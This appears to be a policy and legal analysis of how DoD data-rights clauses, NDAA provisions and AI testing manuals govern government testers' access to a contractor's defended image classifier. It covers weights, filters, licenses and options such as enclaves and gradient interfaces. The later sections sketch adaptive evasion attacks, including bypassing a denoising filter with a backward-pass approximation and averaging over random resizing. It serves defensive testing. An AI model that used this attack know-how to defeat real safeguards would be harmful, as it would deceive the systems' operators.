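Software is commercial if it is developed or regularly used for nongovernmental purposes and a company has sold, licensed or offered it to the public. It also qualifies if it will be on sale in time for delivery, or if it meets one of these tests and needs only minor modification for the military.

A model that counts cars in parking lots might well be commercial, but it is debatable whether it would still be after retraining to recognize tanks. That depends on whether the retraining is a minor modification, meaning one that doesn't significantly alter the software's nongovernmental function or is of a type that sellers customarily provide in the commercial marketplace. AI companies often retrain models on a customer's images, which would help a contractor seeking commercial treatment.

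No standard DFARS clause sets the government's rights in commercial software. The government takes the license the company offers to the public, unless that license conflicts with federal procurement law or doesn't meet the users' needs. Contracting officers cannot require the company to supply technical information it doesn't customarily give the public, except for documentation of changes made at government expense. They can ask for more and pay for it, but the company can refuse.

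A product's commercial status is a bigger obstacle for testers than restricted rights. The contracting officer can order the source code for a privately funded military product under a narrow license, but may not be able to require it for a commercial product.

Clause -7990 covers technical data about commercial products. It generally lets the government use the data internally, but not for manufacture. But the department's policy is to acquire only the data that customers usually get, with some exceptions such as repair information, so a contract might not require the vendor to deliver anything useful to a tester.

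Young AI companies may get commercial treatment more easily than established contractors. The rewritten DFARS still allows the department to treat supplies and services from "nontraditional defense contractors" as commercial, according to *Deconstructing the DFARS Overhaul*. The category covers many firms that have done little or no conventional defense work. A program office that relies on this authority should check how it affects data rights, because the office could end up with commercial terms for a product that only the military buys.

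### Other transaction agreements

The Defense Department can also buy research and prototypes through other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules. The standard data clauses don't apply automatically, so the parties negotiate their own terms.

An agreement could help testers by stating in one paragraph that government employees will receive the weights, may switch off the randomness and may run attacks on as many machines as they need. But if the two sides rush to build a prototype and the agreement doesn't cover the internals, no standard license applies in its place. By the time the Army wants to buy the finished product, it may have no other supplier, and the contractor can charge more as a result.

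### Which license covers which internal

The DFARS definitions predate the current use of AI and don't mention model weights. They distinguish software, technical data and databases. Software includes programs, source code, algorithms, formulae, design details and related material that would let someone recreate the software. Technical data is recorded scientific or technical information other than software. A database is a collection of data that a computer can process, and it is not software.

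The table applies these definitions to the classifier. The entries are a reading of the text and not settled law.

| Internal | Likely category | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Source code for the filter and resizing | Software | Little |
| Random-number design, including the resizing range | Software, as code or design details | A list of seeds might be only data |
| Weights and checkpoints | Software, or a database that may also be technical data | The definition of a program fits instructions better than learned numbers |
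| Training images and labels | Database | They may not be "scientific or technical" enough to count as technical data |
| Hyperparameters (training settings chosen by the developer) | Software if they are needed to recreate the model, otherwise technical data | The answer depends partly on how the weights are classified |
| Detector threshold | Software | If soldiers set it themselves, the manual may have to explain it |
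| Report on a test that the contract required | Technical data with unlimited rights | The contractor may omit details |

An engineer's memo on how the filter works counts as software rather than technical data, because software includes algorithms and design details even on paper. A user manual falls into a separate category because it explains what the software can do or how to use it, and the government gets unlimited rights in any manual that the contract orders.

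Whether weights count as software is debatable. They arguably do, because nobody could recreate the classifier without them. But a weight file is also a collection of numbers that a separate program reads, which fits the definition of a database. A database can't be software, but it could be technical data if its contents are scientific or technical.

If privately funded weights are software, the standard license lets the Army use them with only one computer at a time. That would rule out the experiment in which many copies of an AI agent attack the classifier in parallel, unless the contract permitted more. If the weights are technical data, limited rights don't restrict the number of government computers, but the Army may not use the data "for manufacture". A contractor could argue that using the weights or training records to build a substitute model is manufacture, and a tester would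 reply that a model built only to design attacks isn't a product.

Suppose the contractor collected 200,000 training photographs of vehicles at its own expense. If the collection is neither software nor technical data, none of the four standard licenses clearly covers it, so the Army would need a separate contract term to copy the photographs or train a substitute model on them.

The parties can avoid most of these arguments by naming each internal and stating what the government may do with it. The DFARS allows specially negotiated licenses as long as the government gets at least limited rights in technical data and restricted rights in software. A useful term would let testers use the internals on any number of government computers, modify them for testing, and train substitute models.

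### Three versions of the Army's purchase

If the Army paid for the entire defense under an ordinary contract, it has unlimited rights in the software, so its employees may inspect the code, remove the random resizing, attack the result and give a copy to anyone they choose. The Army still needs a copy of the code to do this, and if the program office forgot to order one but included the deferred ordering clause, it can order one during the three-year period.

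If the contractor developed the defense with its own money and sells it only to the military, the Army has restricted rights. If the Army has the source code, its employees may read and modify it, for instance by fixing the random seed or replacing the filter with a smooth function on the backward pass. They may also attack the defense, because the license doesn't limit the government's own use to particular purposes. The same restrictions apply to the modified version.

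The Army's position is weaker if the contractor delivers only a compiled program. Army employees can run the program and attack it with queries. The license's wording also implies that they may decompile the program while modifying it, because the license restricts what outside recipients may do with software the government has decompiled. A contract that stated this permission directly would be better.

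It appears that the Army could insist on the source code in this case. The rules forbid contracting officers from making an award depend on a company's giving up more than the standard rights in privately funded software, but ordering source code with restricted rights asks only for the standard license. The company can put a high price on the source code or decide not to bid. When the Army compares offers, it may consider how each bidder's restrictions would affect it.

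In the third version, the classifier is a commercial product with a standard license, and the Army's employees may do only what that license permits. If the company publishes the classifier's weights and code, the employees may be able to inspect and modify everything. If it sells access to a closed product, they may see only inputs and outputs, and many commercial licenses prohibit reverse engineering. Even repeated attacks through the ordinary interface could violate a license that prohibits attempts to get around the product's protections. The Army would have to negotiate permission for such testing before signing.

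The contractor's control has one exception. If the Army paid to adapt the filter for drone images, it can require documentation of that change. This might reveal the new resizing range but not the design of the original filter.

Testing policy may give government testers other grounds for requesting information, but the Army can't determine from that policy alone which files a particular contractor must deliver.

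### Claiming a restriction and challenging it

A company that wants to restrict the government's rights must attach a list to its offer that names each item, the reason for the restriction, the license category and the person or company claiming the restriction. An entry for the classifier might read "denoising filter source code; developed exclusively at private expense; restricted rights", followed by the company's name. If the company leaves out the list and doesn't supply it when asked, it can't win the contract.

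From the list, the program office can learn which parts of the defense it may have trouble sharing while other bidders are still competing, though listing an item doesn't settle who has which rights. Under the older clause, *Rights in Technical Data* (2025), a contractor can add items after the award if it has new information, or if it left them out by accident and the omission wouldn't have materially affected the choice of winner.

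The contractor must also mark what it delivers with one of the authorized legends. A stamp reading "proprietary, not for adversarial testing" wouldn't qualify. The government would ask the contractor to fix the marking, and after 60 days could correct or remove it at the contractor's expense.

If a contractor forgets to mark software or data, the government may presume that it can release the material without restriction. The contractor normally has six months to ask for permission to add the missing legend, but even then the government isn't liable for anything it disclosed in the meantime. An engineer who sends the Army an unmarked description of the filter under the contract could lose the company's protection.

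The government can challenge a restriction if it has reasonable grounds to think it invalid, but not merely because it wants broader rights. For example, the Army might find that the contractor charged the filter engineers' hours directly to an earlier Army contract. The contracting officer can ask for an explanation and records, then issue a formal challenge. The contractor has 60 days to respond, and the officer normally has another 60 days to decide. Both deadlines can be extended, and the government usually has to respect the restriction during any appeal. A tester with a six-week test slot therefore can't count on a challenge to lift the restriction in time.

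Commercial products are harder to challenge because the government must presume that the company developed them entirely at private expense unless the contracting officer has specific information showing otherwise.

Under the DFARS rewrite, the government can challenge most restrictions until six years after final payment or delivery, whichever is later, up from three years. It can challenge a fraudulent claim of restriction at any time. *Deconstructing the DFARS Overhaul* points out that contracting officers must now also resolve questions about restrictions before the award, whereas earlier guidance told them to avoid most such challenges during a competition.

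Subcontractors get the same protection as the main contractor. If a small firm supplied the filter and doesn't want the main contractor to see its records, it can ask to deal with the government directly.

A successful challenge changes only the license. If the Army never ordered the source code under the contract, it could prove that it had unlimited rights in the filter and still not have a copy of the code.

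### What Congress has changed and may change

Congress revisits these rules in its annual defense authorization act. The debate has mostly been about a "right to repair", meaning the military's ability to get the information it needs to fix its own equipment, but the same data rights rules apply to AI defenses.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 left out a bipartisan right-to-repair provision. According to Morgan Lewis' *Defense Funding and Policies Set for Next Year* (2025), section 805 instead requires a digital system for tracking certain data and checking contractors' compliance with related requirements. Morrison Foerster's *FY26 NDAA Taking Stock of Repair Data* (2025), written shortly before the act became law, describes the system as an inventory of maintenance and repair data, with a 90-day deadline. Such an inventory might not include the attack used to train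 a classifier.

In Fox News' *Trump-backed military right-to-repair plan stripped from Congress' final defense bill*, a House Armed Services Committee spokesperson described the purpose of the 2026 requirements more broadly, saying the department must look for missing data rights and determine whether the cause is "a defective law or a defective contract". For AI testers, a defective contract is often the likelier cause, because existing rules already allow program offices to order a great deal from vendors.

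The 2026 act also contains an AI-specific provision on data rights, but it is for the intelligence community. Section 6602(d) directs the intelligence community's chief information officer to develop model contract terms on technical data rights, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). An ordinary Army program could borrow the terms once they exist, but the provision doesn't require it to. LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, includes security requirements for buying AI systems in its list of the act's other notable provisions, but not a general license to inspect AI defenses.

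The House and Senate defense authorization bills for fiscal 2027 would make government purpose rights the default license for technical data and software delivered to the department. Under the House version, a contractor that wanted a narrower license would have to prove its entitlement by clear and convincing evidence, according to IPO's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY2027 NDAA with Military Right-To-Repair Provisions*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) attributes the same standard to the Senate version.

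The Senate's version is also narrower in that it applies to noncommercial products, according to a passage quoted by Defense Daily. It covers those bought through a contract or an "other agreement," which probably includes other transaction agreements. Field (2026) adds in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate bill doesn't address how the rights would pass down to commercial suppliers or subcontractors.

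In early October 2026, the House and Senate were still reconciling their versions, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. If either default became law, the Army could more easily share the filter's code with outside experts. But the default applies only to what a contractor delivers, so a program office that ordered just a sealed unit would have broader rights in that unit but would not receive its source code.

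### The argument over trade secrets

Companies say they invest in products because they expect to control them. The Chamber does not want Congress to force manufacturers to give up intellectual property rights that it considers necessary for continued investment. Representative Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, opposed the House amendment, arguing that it would give the government overly broad rights to privately funded property.

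The worry about competitors is especially serious for an AI defense. Government purpose rights include competitive procurement, so the Army could give the filter's code to a rival to build the next version. The original contractor would keep the exclusive right to commercial sales during the five-year period, but that right is worth little if the military is the only buyer. A filter is also easier to copy than an aircraft engine, because a rival with the source code doesn't need a factory.

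Some companies may decide not to bid. The DFARS's stated reason for not demanding unusual information about commercial products is to encourage companies to offer them. It's hard to know how many AI firms would stay away, because companies seldom have to explain why they didn't bid.

The Chamber also argues that the department can already negotiate and pay for extra rights. It can, but it may be negotiating with the only company that understands the system. The Chamber's summary of existing law also oversimplifies by treating unlimited rights, which normally require full government funding, as the same thing as government purpose rights, which are standard for mixed funding.

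Representative Pat Harrigan's office said the House amendment would let the department maintain equipment without relying on contractor monopolies, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* raises a similar concern about AI. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the Army, and the article argues that this arrangement discourages the military from building its own expertise. It also describes fears that contractors could shut off or restrict critical systems.

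Dependence on one vendor makes a security claim harder to check. If only the contractor can see how the classifier's defense works, the Army has to accept the contractor's explanation of every good test result. It also has to go back to the contractor after every update, because the update may have changed the defense.

Some scholars dispute that broader government access would expose companies' secrets. They argue that the 2027 provisions would protect patents and trade secrets while strengthening national defense (Robertson, 2026, *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights*). They may be right about repair manuals, but their argument doesn't fully address the concern of a company whose rival could use its code to compete for the next Army contract.

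Much of this dispute concerns rights that testers don't need, such as the right to hire a rival to build another classifier. A government team can test the classifier thoroughly with restricted rights if it has the source code, the weights and permission to use enough computers. A contractor's fear of losing future business is a good reason to resist government purpose rights in a privately funded classifier, but a much weaker reason to keep it from Army employees who may use it only inside the government. This argument is harder to make if the Army needs an outside firm to do the testing.

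The program office has its best chance to secure access to a defense's internals before it chooses a contractor. It can then tell every bidder which internals it wants, ask for separate prices and compare the restrictions. One bidder might offer the complete defense for government testing at an extra $400,000, and another might offer only a sealed unit. The office could then decide whether the second bidder's lower price was worth the weaker test evidence.

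## What testing rules entitle government testers to see

If the Army never ordered the denoising filter in its contract, its testers may turn to the Defense Department's testing rules. Those rules direct program offices to give testers a good deal of information about an AI model. However, they bind the department's staff, not its vendors, and they cover a trained model much more thoroughly than the defenses around it.

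The main text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live fire testing traditionally means firing real weapons at a vehicle or aircraft to see how well it withstands them, but the department now also applies the term to tests with cyber and electronic attacks. The manual took effect on December 9, 2024, the same day as *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the broader instruction it implements.

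### Access to data and models

Under the manual, most of the duties fall to the program manager, who runs the program office. The manager must ensure that operational test agencies and live fire testers have access to the training data, its metadata and the model's technical specifications. Working with the developer, the manager must also make available to the program's test working group the developer datasets, trained models and associated data rights that testers need to evaluate the model's performance. Under the instruction, this group includes operational testers, AI experts, system users and an intelligence representative.

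Under the manual, testers also work with the program manager on contract terms that would give the government access to the developer's datasets, model architectures, trained parameters (the weights) and training methods, such as hyperparameter choices. The terms would also cover the developer's computing environment and configuration management network, where a developer would normally track versions of its code and models. Under the Department of Defense instruction, the working group advises the program manager on access to algorithms as well as data and models, and "algorithm" describes a filter more naturally than "trained model" does.

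These passages give testers of the Army's classifier good grounds to ask for its weights, training images and record of adversarial training, but weaker grounds to ask for the filter and the resizing range.

### The argument for a broad reading

The testers' best argument starts from live fire testing. The Department of Defense manual requires it to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction." The glossary defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system, for instance to make it produce inaccurate results. A printed roof panel clearly fits that definition. The program manager must provide technical specifications, which are supposed to support live fire testing. If that testing has to include evasion, the specifications should be detailed enough to design an evasion attack.

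The manual's use of "performance" also helps the testers. It lists accuracy, precision, recall and "robustness against adversarial inputs" as examples of what to measure when evaluating a model's performance, so the material needed to evaluate performance should include whatever testers need to measure robustness. The instruction also requires survivability testing to identify vulnerabilities and the effectiveness of any "survivability enhancement features". That requirement doesn't mention AI defenses, but a filter that a contractor sells as protection against deception is arguably such a feature.

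A reluctant program manager could reply that the manual doesn't define "technical specifications" or mention adaptive attacks. A team that copied a panel from a published paper, laid it on a truck and flew the drone over it would have included evasion in its test. If the panel failed because the filter smoothed it away, the team could report that the classifier had passed without clearly contradicting the manual's wording.

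The program manager might also argue that live fire testing doesn't apply. The instruction reserves it for systems that can "degrade, disable, deceive, or destroy forces or missions" and are critical to operations. A classifier that labels trucks for an analyst may not qualify, although one that chooses targets for a weapon probably would. Without live fire testing, there would be no explicit requirement to test evasion. Operational testing would still have to include the relevant non-kinetic threats, and the instruction lists AI-based threats among those that test planners should consider.

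The glossary also defines extraction oddly, as retrieving information or features from data using AI techniques. This describes what a classifier does with a photograph rather than how an enemy steals a model. The Department of Defense guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems uses the usual security meaning, in which adversaries query a system to reverse-engineer sensitive information. Testers should use that meaning, because testing for this kind of extraction could show how much an enemy could learn about the filter from a captured unit.

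### Gaps in the manual's wording

The contract passage asks for access in enough detail "to evaluate developer's model performance results." This wording suits a tester who wants to check the contractor's numbers. If the contractor reports 94% accuracy on ordinary images, the Army can check that figure by running the weights on the same images, without knowing how to attack the filter.

The wording is more useful if the contractor has made a claim about robustness. If its report gives a robust accuracy of 62%, for example, the testers can say that they can't evaluate this result without trying a better attack, which requires knowing the filter and the resizing range. A program office that wants access to a defense should therefore require bidders to report robust accuracy and describe the attack they used.

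Much of the manual addresses a different risk, that test results will mislead because the developer trained or tuned the model on the test images. Testers must therefore reserve images that the developer never sees. This is sensible, but a filter that defeats standard attacks will also defeat them on new images.

The manual also states that testing of the standalone model "may include" its performance under adversarial attack, while testing of the complete system "must include" the consequences of its vulnerabilities. Soldiers will use the complete system, but testers usually need the separate parts to compute gradients.

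The table compares the manual with the disclosure package described earlier. Its judgments are interpretations of the manual, which a program manager or contractor might read differently.

| Item | Closest wording in the manual | How well it covers the item |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trained models and trained parameters | Clearly |
| Training data | Training data, metadata and developer datasets | Clearly |
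| Training attack, loss and limits | Training methodologies | Well, since adversarial training is a training method |
| Checkpoints | Configuration management network | Only if the developer keeps them there |
| Preprocessing filter | Model technical specifications, or the configuration management network | Weakly, with no mention of preprocessing |
| Distribution of random changes, with seed control | Model technical specifications | Weakly, with no mention of randomization in a defense |
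| Attack detector and its threshold | Testers must consider each model in a system that has several | Partly, if the detector is itself a model |
| Deployed version and record of compression | Evaluators must consider the effects of compression or conversion | As something to test, but not as something to deliver |
| Working installation | Computing environment and software emulations | Partly, and only if the contract provides for it |

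Testers' right to see the filter's internals may depend on how the filter works. The manual's definition of an AI model covers any component that applies AI and turns inputs into outputs by computational, statistical or machine-learning methods. A neural network trained to remove noise fits this definition, so testers could request its learned parameters. A simple blurring routine probably doesn't, even though it may interfere with an attack just as much.

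A learned filter might also fall outside the manual, which doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". An update is promised when testing procedures for these mature. Diffusion filters are generative models, so a contractor could argue that the manual covers the Army's classifier but not the diffusion filter in front of it. The Army could answer that the manual covers the system as a whole, and that adding a filter doesn't take an image classifier outside it.

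For other products, the exclusion removes much more. It covers a language model that summarizes intelligence reports, along with any defense against prompt injection. It also covers a drone that learned to fly by reinforcement learning. The general instruction still applies to these systems, so the working group can advise on access to algorithms and models, but the program manager has no AI-specific duty to provide the weights.

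### What happens if the vendor refuses

The manual applies to the Defense Department's offices, military departments and agencies, but it doesn't list contractors. If the Army's contractor declines to hand over the filter, the testers can complain that the program manager hasn't met a duty, but the contractor can point out that it never agreed to deliver the filter. The program manager would then have to negotiate with a company that has already won the contract.

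The duty to make "associated data rights" available has the same weakness. A program manager can pass on a license that the government holds but can't broaden it by citing the manual. Similarly, under the Department of Defense instruction, cleared people with a need to know are to get prompt access to datasets, including proprietary ones, "as data are made available by program managers." This helps a tester only if the program office has received the data.

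The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can put pressure on a program on the oversight list because, under the instruction, the operational test can't begin until the Director approves the test plan and resources. Many programs need that test before they can go into full production or field their software. The Director could refuse to approve a plan that left testers without the filter, and the delay would give both the program manager and the contractor a reason to settle.

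This pressure works best early, and the instruction requires test planning to start alongside the acquisition strategy so that testers can influence the contract. If the Director first learns of the sealed unit a month before the test, the only choices may be an expensive contract change, a delay or a weak test.

Programs that aren't on the list still have to follow the manual, but they don't need the Director's approval for their plans. The manual lets the Director approve exceptions only for listed programs and doesn't name anyone to approve them for the rest. An Army program manager with a small classifier might skip the access requirement without anyone outside the Army noticing.

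### The Director's right to see records

Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code gives the Director a separate right of access to "all records and data in the Department of Defense" that are necessary for the job. This right is strong in some ways, because the Director decides what is necessary and the section has no exception for trade secrets. If the contractor has delivered the filter's source code to the Army program office, the office has no obvious basis for keeping it from the Director.

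The phrase "in the Department of Defense" is hard to apply to files that a contractor holds. A file that exists only on the contractor's server isn't plainly in the department, even if the Army paid for it. The Director could argue that the department controls code that Army engineers can log in and read without downloading it, or files that the contractor stores and the Army has a right to order later, but the section doesn't settle the question.

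The right also belongs to the Director, not the Army's operational test agency, so a tester who wanted to use it would have to involve the Director's office. And a right to review records doesn't clearly include a right to run the filter. The license would still determine whether anyone could load it onto a government computer and attack it.

In 2018, Congress added another provision, which may reach further because it doesn't contain the words "in the Department of Defense". It gives the Director prompt access to "all data regarding modeling and simulation activity" that the military proposes to use in support of operational or live fire tests, including data from checks on the simulation's validity. If the Army proposed to replace some drone flights with the contractor's own simulation of the classifier, the Director could ask for the data behind the simulation, which might show how it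 models the filter. The provision doesn't specify whether a contractor must comply, but the Director could refuse to rely on a simulation whose data the contractor withheld.

Unlike the testing director's provision, the law on cost estimates explicitly mentions proprietary information. Section 3223, which PolicyRisk's *Director* reproduces, concerns the Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, who reviews what major weapons will cost. The defense secretary must ensure that this official has timely access to records and data in the department, "including classified and proprietary information".

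The absence of those words is weak evidence that Congress meant to deny the testing director access to trade secrets, because "all records and data" is already broad. The difference may only reflect when each text was drafted, since Congress created the director's office in 1983 and the wording on cost records comes from a 2009 law. Adding "proprietary" to section 139 would keep contractors from arguing that the omission was deliberate, but it wouldn't help with files on a contractor's server. The cost analysts' right is also limited to records "in the Department of Defense".

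### Advice in the developmental testing guidebooks

The Department of Defense's guidebooks for developmental testers discuss contractors' secrets more openly, but they aren't binding. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes itself as guidance, and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that "this guidebook is not a directive."

The AI guidebook warns that contractors may be reluctant to share artificial training data they have generated, and that testing takes longer without it. It recommends that testers tell the program office what each piece of information is worth, and adds that the office might sometimes ask for bids with different levels of sharing. Suppose a test team costs $60,000 a week and would need five weeks to rebuild a filter that the contractor withheld. Access to the real filter would save $300,000 in labor, which covers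 most of the $400,000 that one bidder in the earlier example charged for the complete defense. It would also let the testers attack the real filter instead of their imitation.

The guidebook relays advice from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office that testers should create adversarial examples during testing and development. It also recommends searching for a model's worst failures separately from measuring its average performance, because ordinary test designs assume that a system behaves smoothly between the points tested. This guidance is closer to what the Army needs than the manual's one-word requirement to include evasion. But the guidebook doesn't explain how to attack a filter or average over random changes, and it leaves AI-specific cyber risks to a later guide.

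The guidebook acknowledges that the government sometimes can't query a model separately from the rest of a system, let alone look inside it. Testers should then design tests for common machine learning failures, such as sensitivity to small changes, and may need to use simulation to look for the worst cases. This advice is reasonable, but the guidebook also explains that the most faithful simulations run the system's actual software, and that the government must have bought the rights to it. A program office that failed to get access for testing may also be unable to build a good simulation.

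The autonomous systems guidebook lists the same problem among its data challenges. According to the guidebook, testing is harder when independent government testers can't access or duplicate key data that vendors hold, or when vendors are unclear about how their own tools work. Nobody may then know how robust a machine-learning component is. The guidebook suggests remedies such as open system architectures, which make it easier to separate a product's parts, and instruments that record how a system reaches its decisions. Both have to be in the design, and probably in the contract, before testing starts.

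That guidebook doesn't cover decision aids that take no physical action, so it wouldn't apply to the Army's classifier if the classifier only labeled images for an analyst. It would apply if the labels helped steer the drone.

### The rules and the staff in late 2026

It isn't clear whether the manual has changed since 2024. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the department's acquisition university, has entries up to April 2026 and shows no revision of the parent instruction. But it omits both the AI manual and the September 2025 guidebook, so it can't show whether the manual has been revised. A program office should check the department's directives website before it cites a paragraph of the manual in a negotiation.

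The log does list changes to policies related to the manual. In January 2026, the department replaced its process for setting military requirements. The AI guidebook discusses the old process at length, so that part is out of date, but its advice on contracts doesn't depend on that process. In April, the department amended its instruction on the main routes for buying equipment. The AI manual applies to purchases by any of those routes.

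The parent instruction also appears to cite the wrong manual number. It directs operational test agencies to follow manual 5000.97 for AI-enabled systems, but the AI manual is 5000.101. The mistake probably has no legal effect, since the AI manual names the instruction as its basis, but a contractor's lawyer might raise it.

The May 2025 cut to the Director's staff may matter more than any of this wording. GAO's figures imply that the office had about three programs per authorized civilian position before the cut and nearly four by January 2026, even though its oversight list had shrunk by a third. The shorter list also gives the Director fewer chances to hold up a test because testers lack the filter.

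The U.S. Code requires the Director to have "sufficient professional staff" but doesn't give a number. GAO found that the remaining staff were overloaded, so the office may have fallen short of that standard.

The Army's operational test agency, not the Director's staff, would normally attack the classifier. The cut therefore reduces the number of people who can read a test plan, see that the testers will get the weights but not the filter, and object, rather than directly reducing the number who can write an adaptive attack. An AI model could help find such an omission, but an official still has to decide whether to delay the program over it.

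The same office issued the manual, so it would presumably have to write the promised rules for generative AI. Until it does, a program manager who buys a defended language model has no operational testing manual for AI, and the testers' access depends mainly on what the program office put in the contract.

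## Giving testers access while protecting trade secrets

A contract can give the Army a copy of the filter without specifying who will examine it. The Army's operational test agency may have nobody who can write an adaptive attack, so it may hire an outside laboratory that also works for the contractor's rivals. The contractor will want to know who sees the code and what they can take away.

### Who may see the code

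The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Violators face a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and they lose their jobs. The act doesn't generally cover the staff of outside firms, whose confidentiality duties come from contracts.

Before Congress changed the law in 2009, a company that helped the Defense Department oversee a program usually couldn't look at another company's privately funded data or software, according to *DoD Adopts Final Rules* (2013), a summary by the law firm Garvey Schubert Barer. Section 3772 of Title 10, *Rights in Technical Data*, now lets the department show its advisers any technical data that a company delivers under a contract, even if the license would otherwise forbid it. The section doesn't mention software, but the department's acquisition rules, the DFARS,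 extend the permission to software.

The DFARS calls such an adviser a covered Government support contractor. Under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, the main purpose of the firm's contract must be to give the government independent and impartial advice or technical assistance on a program, rather than to supply a product or service for it. The firm can't be affiliated with the program's main contractor, a first-tier subcontractor (one that works directly for the main contractor), or a direct competitor of either.

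A laboratory that the Army hires to attack the classifier and report the results would probably qualify. A company that the Army hires to build attack tools has a weaker case, because its contract is mainly for a product.

The rules leave a gap in protection for small suppliers. Suppose the main contractor buys the defended model from a software company, which buys the filter from a three-person firm. The filter firm is a second-tier subcontractor, so a laboratory affiliated with its direct competitor might still qualify for access and read its code. When a commenter pointed out that support firms could have ties to lower-tier subcontractors, the Department of Defense replied in *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Government Support Contractor Access to Technical Data* (2013) that the law permits such ties and that other restrictions prevent competitive harm.

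Another commenter worried that one division of a large defense company might collect competitors' secrets while advising the government. DoD pointed to the ban on affiliation with direct competitors and to its conflict-of-interest rules, which restrict a firm from advising on matters in which it has a financial interest. These answers are reasonable, but a large company that sells no drone classifier today could bid to supply one later.

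A firm that qualifies must also accept clause 252.227-7025, *Limitations on the Use or Disclosure of Government-Furnished Information* (2023). New contracts use clause -7994, which has nearly identical terms. The firm may use the filter's code only to advise the government on that program, and may not use it to compete for any contract, government or private. It must tell the owner within 30 days of getting access and hold its employees to the same duties. If the owner asks, the firm must sign a nondisclosure agreement directly with the owner. The owner can sue the firm for misuse.

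Thirty days is a long time for an owner who would have objected to the release. DoD rules require the government to give notice before releasing privately funded technical data, except for emergency repairs. They don't appear to require advance notice for software, which includes the filter's code, so a contractor might ask for it in the contract.

Companies told DoD that standard commercial agreements usually contain more terms than the clause does, and the department answered that the two sides of a direct agreement may add terms only if both agree. For example, the filter's maker could ask that engineers who read its code stay off rival projects for a year, and the laboratory could refuse. The contracting officer doesn't have to collect these agreements or check that anyone signed them, but the clause binds the laboratory either way.

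These duties are hard to enforce. If an engineer reads the filter's code and two years later helps another client design a similar filter, the owner may never find out. If the owner does find out, it would have to show that the idea came from its code.

Some of the limits could also hinder testing. The government may not let an outside firm decompile, disassemble or reverse engineer privately funded software "for any other purpose". That phrase might refer only to purposes outside the firm's task, or the clause might forbid reverse engineering altogether. Testers with the source code don't need to decompile anything, but testers with only a compiled filter might probe it to work out its strength setting, which a contractor could call reverse engineering. The limit of one computer at a time also applies to outside firms. A small-business clause reproduced in eCFR's *Rights in Other Than Commercial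 Technical Data and Computer Software* (2025) contains the same restrictions.

A laboratory whose contract lacks the clause must sign the department's standard use and nondisclosure agreement, which is stricter. For privately funded software, the agreement forbids the recipient to "enhance, decompile, disassemble, or reverse engineer" the program. The recipient must also destroy all copies within 30 days of an agreed date. A university team that switched off the random resizing as part of its testing might break this agreement. The owner's written permission would avoid these problems, and the program office could ask every bidder to give that permission in advance for a named list of laboratories.

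### Six ways to arrange access

The contractor's risk also depends on where the testers work and what they can copy. The table compares six arrangements. An enclave here means a set of isolated government computers from which testers can't remove files without a review.

| Arrangement | Adaptive attacks that remain possible | What can leak | Who can interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full delivery to the testers | All | The whole defense, through the testers' network or staff | The contractor, by delivering a version that differs from the fielded one |
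| Secured government enclave | All, within the enclave's computing power | Whatever testers remember or the review misses | The contractor, as with full delivery, and security staff who delay tools or results |
| Inspection at the contractor's site | All, if testers may run their own tools for long enough | What testers remember, and the testers' methods | The contractor, which controls the computers |
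| Interface that returns gradients | Gradient attacks, if testers can also see the filter's output and set the seed | The model's behavior, and possibly a close copy of it | The contractor, by returning misleading gradients |
| Contractor runs the testers' code | All in principle, but mistakes take a long time to fix | Data hidden in the results, and the testers' methods | The contractor, by changing the code, the model or the results |
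| Escrow, in which a third party holds a copy | Query attacks and attacks designed on substitutes, until the third party releases the copy | Whatever the third party fails to protect | The contractor, by depositing an incomplete copy |

Full delivery gives testers the most freedom. To check that the contractor delivered the right version, the Army can run the same images through the delivered copy and a unit from the field, using the same seed, and compare the outputs.

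An enclave is nearly as good for the testers if it has enough computing power. The strongest attacks on diffusion filters can take days on several graphics processors, so a room with two ordinary workstations would rule them out. An AI agent that runs on an AI company's servers would send the filter's code to that company, so the Army would need an agent that runs entirely inside the enclave. That agent might be less capable than the best commercial ones.

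Testing at the contractor's site can expose the testers' secrets as well as the contractor's. The contractor can watch which attacks the testers try and adjust the filter to stop those specific attacks. The product would then do better on the next acceptance test even if it was hardly any stronger. To guard against this, testers could hold back a few methods and use them later on a unit that the contractor no longer controls.

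#### An interface that returns gradients

With a gradient interface, testers send an image to the contractor's server and get back the slopes they need to improve an attack, while the code stays with the contractor. But one gradient for the whole system isn't enough. If the filter rounds numbers, the true gradient is zero, so it can't guide an attack. If the contractor's software replaces the filter with an approximation, any mistake in the approximation will affect the testers' results, and a mistake of that kind made SABRE look strong.

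A better interface would split the system in two. Testers would send an image x and receive the filtered image z = g(x). They would then send z with a chosen seed r and receive ∇L(f(z, r), y), the gradient for the random resizing and the model without the filter. With their own smooth replacement h for the filter, they could compute

∇ₓL ≈ J_h(x)ᵀ ∇L(f(z, r), y),

where J_h(x) is a table of slopes that shows how much each number in h's output changes with each pixel of x. If h is the identity function, J_h(x) leaves the gradient as it is, and the result is backward pass differentiable approximation. Testers could choose a different h if the identity worked badly, and average over many values of r.

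Testers could also check the contractor's slopes by making small changes to z. If the interface reports a slope of 0.2 for one pixel, and the testers raise that pixel by 0.01 and keep the same seed, the loss should rise by about 0.002. If the loss doesn't change, something is wrong with the slopes.

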